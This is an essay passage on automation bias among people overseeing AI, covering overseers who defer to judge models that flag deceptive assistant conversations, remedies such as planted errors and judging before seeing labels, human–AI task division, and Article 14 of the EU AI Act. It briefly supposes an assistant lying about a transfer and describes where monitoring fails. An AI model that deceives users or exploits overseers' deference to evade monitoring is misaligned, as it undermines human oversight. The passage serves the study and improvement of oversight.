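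The overseer is in a worse position when there is evidence against the tool's reading, as there always is in automation bias. Suppose she reads message 14, which seems to show that the assistant lied about a transfer, but accepts the judge's label of "honest" without finding out why the two conflict. An engineer later discovers that the transfer succeeded and that message 14 contained a faulty error report. She was right that the assistant was honest, but she didn't know it was, because she had an unanswered reason to doubt the label. If her job required her to read the message and she never opened it, Goldberg's view about what a person should have known could also imply that she lacked knowledge.

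An overseer who always defers to the judge adds no check, even when she knows its error rate. If the judge misses 20% of deceptive conversations, she and the judge together also miss 20%. A colleague who read the transcripts independently and caught half of the missed cases would reduce that to 10%. The employer may think two parties have approved the assistant when all the evidence came from the judge. This matters even if the judge is very accurate, because the employer appointed her to catch the cases it gets wrong.

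Jovchevski and colleagues also object to the strong form on moral grounds, arguing that it interferes with the overseer's autonomy and with her duty to exercise human judgment when the stakes are high. She could fail in that duty and still end up with a true belief.

### Remedies

An employer can plant wrong readings to test whether an overseer notices them. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Suppose a colleague inserts 40 wrong labels over several months and the overseer corrects 30 of them. Her correction rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. The planted labels must resemble the judge's real mistakes, or the overseer may learn to recognise them. The company also has to remove them before it calculates any totals.

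Planted errors are a good way to measure how much people defer to a tool, but there is only weak evidence that they make people more careful afterwards. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants repaired hidden faults about as often after a visible failure as before one.

To guard against anchoring, the overseer can also judge a conversation before she sees the tool's label. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. Judging first also forces her to look at the evidence, which should reduce the weak form of the bias.

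Recording her own answer first doesn't prevent a reviewer from deferring to the tool against her own judgment. The participants in Klingbeil and colleagues' game had already made their own assessment when the AI's advice led many of them to act against it, and the pathologists gave up estimates they had made independently. The record is still valuable because it lets her employer see how often she changes her mind and whether the changes are improvements. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) uses such before-and-after answers to study 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians made decisions about urinary tract infections before and after receiving a diagnostic signal, which the researchers randomly presented as either an AI prediction or a dipstick test of the same accuracy. A company could similarly present the same label as coming from a judge model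 or from a colleague.

Judging first takes time, so the overseer could do it for a random sample of conversations that includes unflagged ones. If the sample left those out, she couldn't make an error of omission in it, and her employer couldn't learn how often she makes them.

Explanations can increase trust when they ought to reduce it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. An explanation of why the aid might err still increased their trust in it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. A judge's written reasons are more likely to help if they point the overseer to something she can check, such as message 14, and she checks it.

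Park and colleagues distinguish between assistance that gives people material to reason with and assistance that reasons for them. A detector of the first kind could list the three most suspicious messages and leave the category and severity blank. That seems sensible, since the auditor would have to choose a category herself, but their experiment didn't compare the two designs.

The evidence on training is indirect. In a 2023 study of mammograms, wrong AI recommendations reduced the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Expertise alone is evidently not enough to prevent these errors, and feedback may not be either, because the fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers who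 tested the Greek teachers, says that training must show people how their judgment is likely to fail, and her team is developing a course based on this principle.

Long use of automation can also weaken the skills that training provides. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", in which she observed that the more a system does, the less practice its operators get at taking over when they have to. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they approve. They recommend rotating overseers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses to software. Their position paper argues for these measures from research on automation and human-computer interaction.

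Jovchevski and colleagues also favour tools that deliberately slow users down by prompting them to reflect or showing them possible reasons to doubt the output. For example, when the judge flags a role-play conversation, a dashboard could show a reminder of the judge's high false-alarm rate on role-play before the overseer accepts the flag.

None of this helps if the organisation punishes disagreement. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the accuracy of risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the professional risk of their decisions. An overseer who must justify every override in writing, but can accept a label with one click, has a similar reason to defer. Her employer could ask for a short reason whether she accepts the label or overrides it.

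The fact-checking experiment supports the more radical change of no longer showing people the AI's answer. Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's assessment | 67.3% |
| People, with a simplified assessment (three levels) | 73.2% |
| People, with the AI's exact assessment | 73.5% |
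| AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment | 74.8% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its assessment | 75.1% |

In a second stage with new participants, actual accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of each prediction. Almost all the benefit of the best arrangement came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and very little from showing people the AI's output. The radiology study likewise concluded that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

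This arrangement requires a judge whose confidence matches its accuracy, and a judge that shares the assistant's blind spots may be confidently wrong. It also counts every mistake equally, whereas an overseer may care most about a few serious ones. If a company lets a judge decide the cases the judge is sure about, people should still read a random sample of them. Better models leave people less to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation on their task.

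### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), providers, the companies that develop the systems, must enable overseers to remain aware of a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that, to their knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

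The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

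Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provision requires only awareness, so a provider might conclude that a warning in the manual is enough. They argue for a stricter reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing doesn't meet that requirement. The example of the Greek teachers supports their concern, since the teachers distrusted AI but still left its harsh mistakes in place.

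The duty also falls only on providers, when it should cover deployers too. Providers control the system's design and instructions, but deployers, the organisations that use it, control workload, training and accountability, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could plausibly read a duty to raise awareness of it into the article.

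Enforcement would be difficult because one bad decision rarely proves that an overseer was biased. An overseer who accepted a wrong label may have read the transcript carefully and made an honest mistake. Investigators would need to examine many decisions and know the right answers, which may be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers selection fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio is 75%, so it fails the provider's test. But EU discrimination law doesn't rely on that threshold, and an overseer who accepted the result might not have made a legal error. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend for now on expert witnesses, who could examine, for example, how long an overseer spent on each decision.

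A provider that wants to avoid liability might encourage overseers to doubt everything. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this could make people reject good output, harming deployers and the people affected by the decisions. The risk is serious because participants in the experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers already gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. It would be better to warn overseers about where the tool tends to fail.

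The Act also makes an exception to Article 14 for some systems that only support human decisions, if the provider concludes from its own assessment that they pose no significant risk. But because of automation bias, such a system's output can become the actual decision. In its SCHUFA judgment on data protection law, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends decisively on it, even though a person at the lender formally has the power to decide.

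Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people interact with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Standards are easier to revise than the Act, and they could include a checklist of causes and remedies. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the most rigorous option, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers would require something so expensive for every high-risk system.

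Paragraph 4(b) is also limited to overreliance on the output of the high-risk system itself, which matters for overseers who rely on judges and auditors. If a bank uses AI to assess loan applications and a separate judge model to monitor it, the provision covers a loan officer who accepts a credit assessment too readily. On its wording, it doesn't cover an overseer who too readily accepts the judge's report that the assessments are fair, unless the judge is part of the high-risk system or is itself high-risk.
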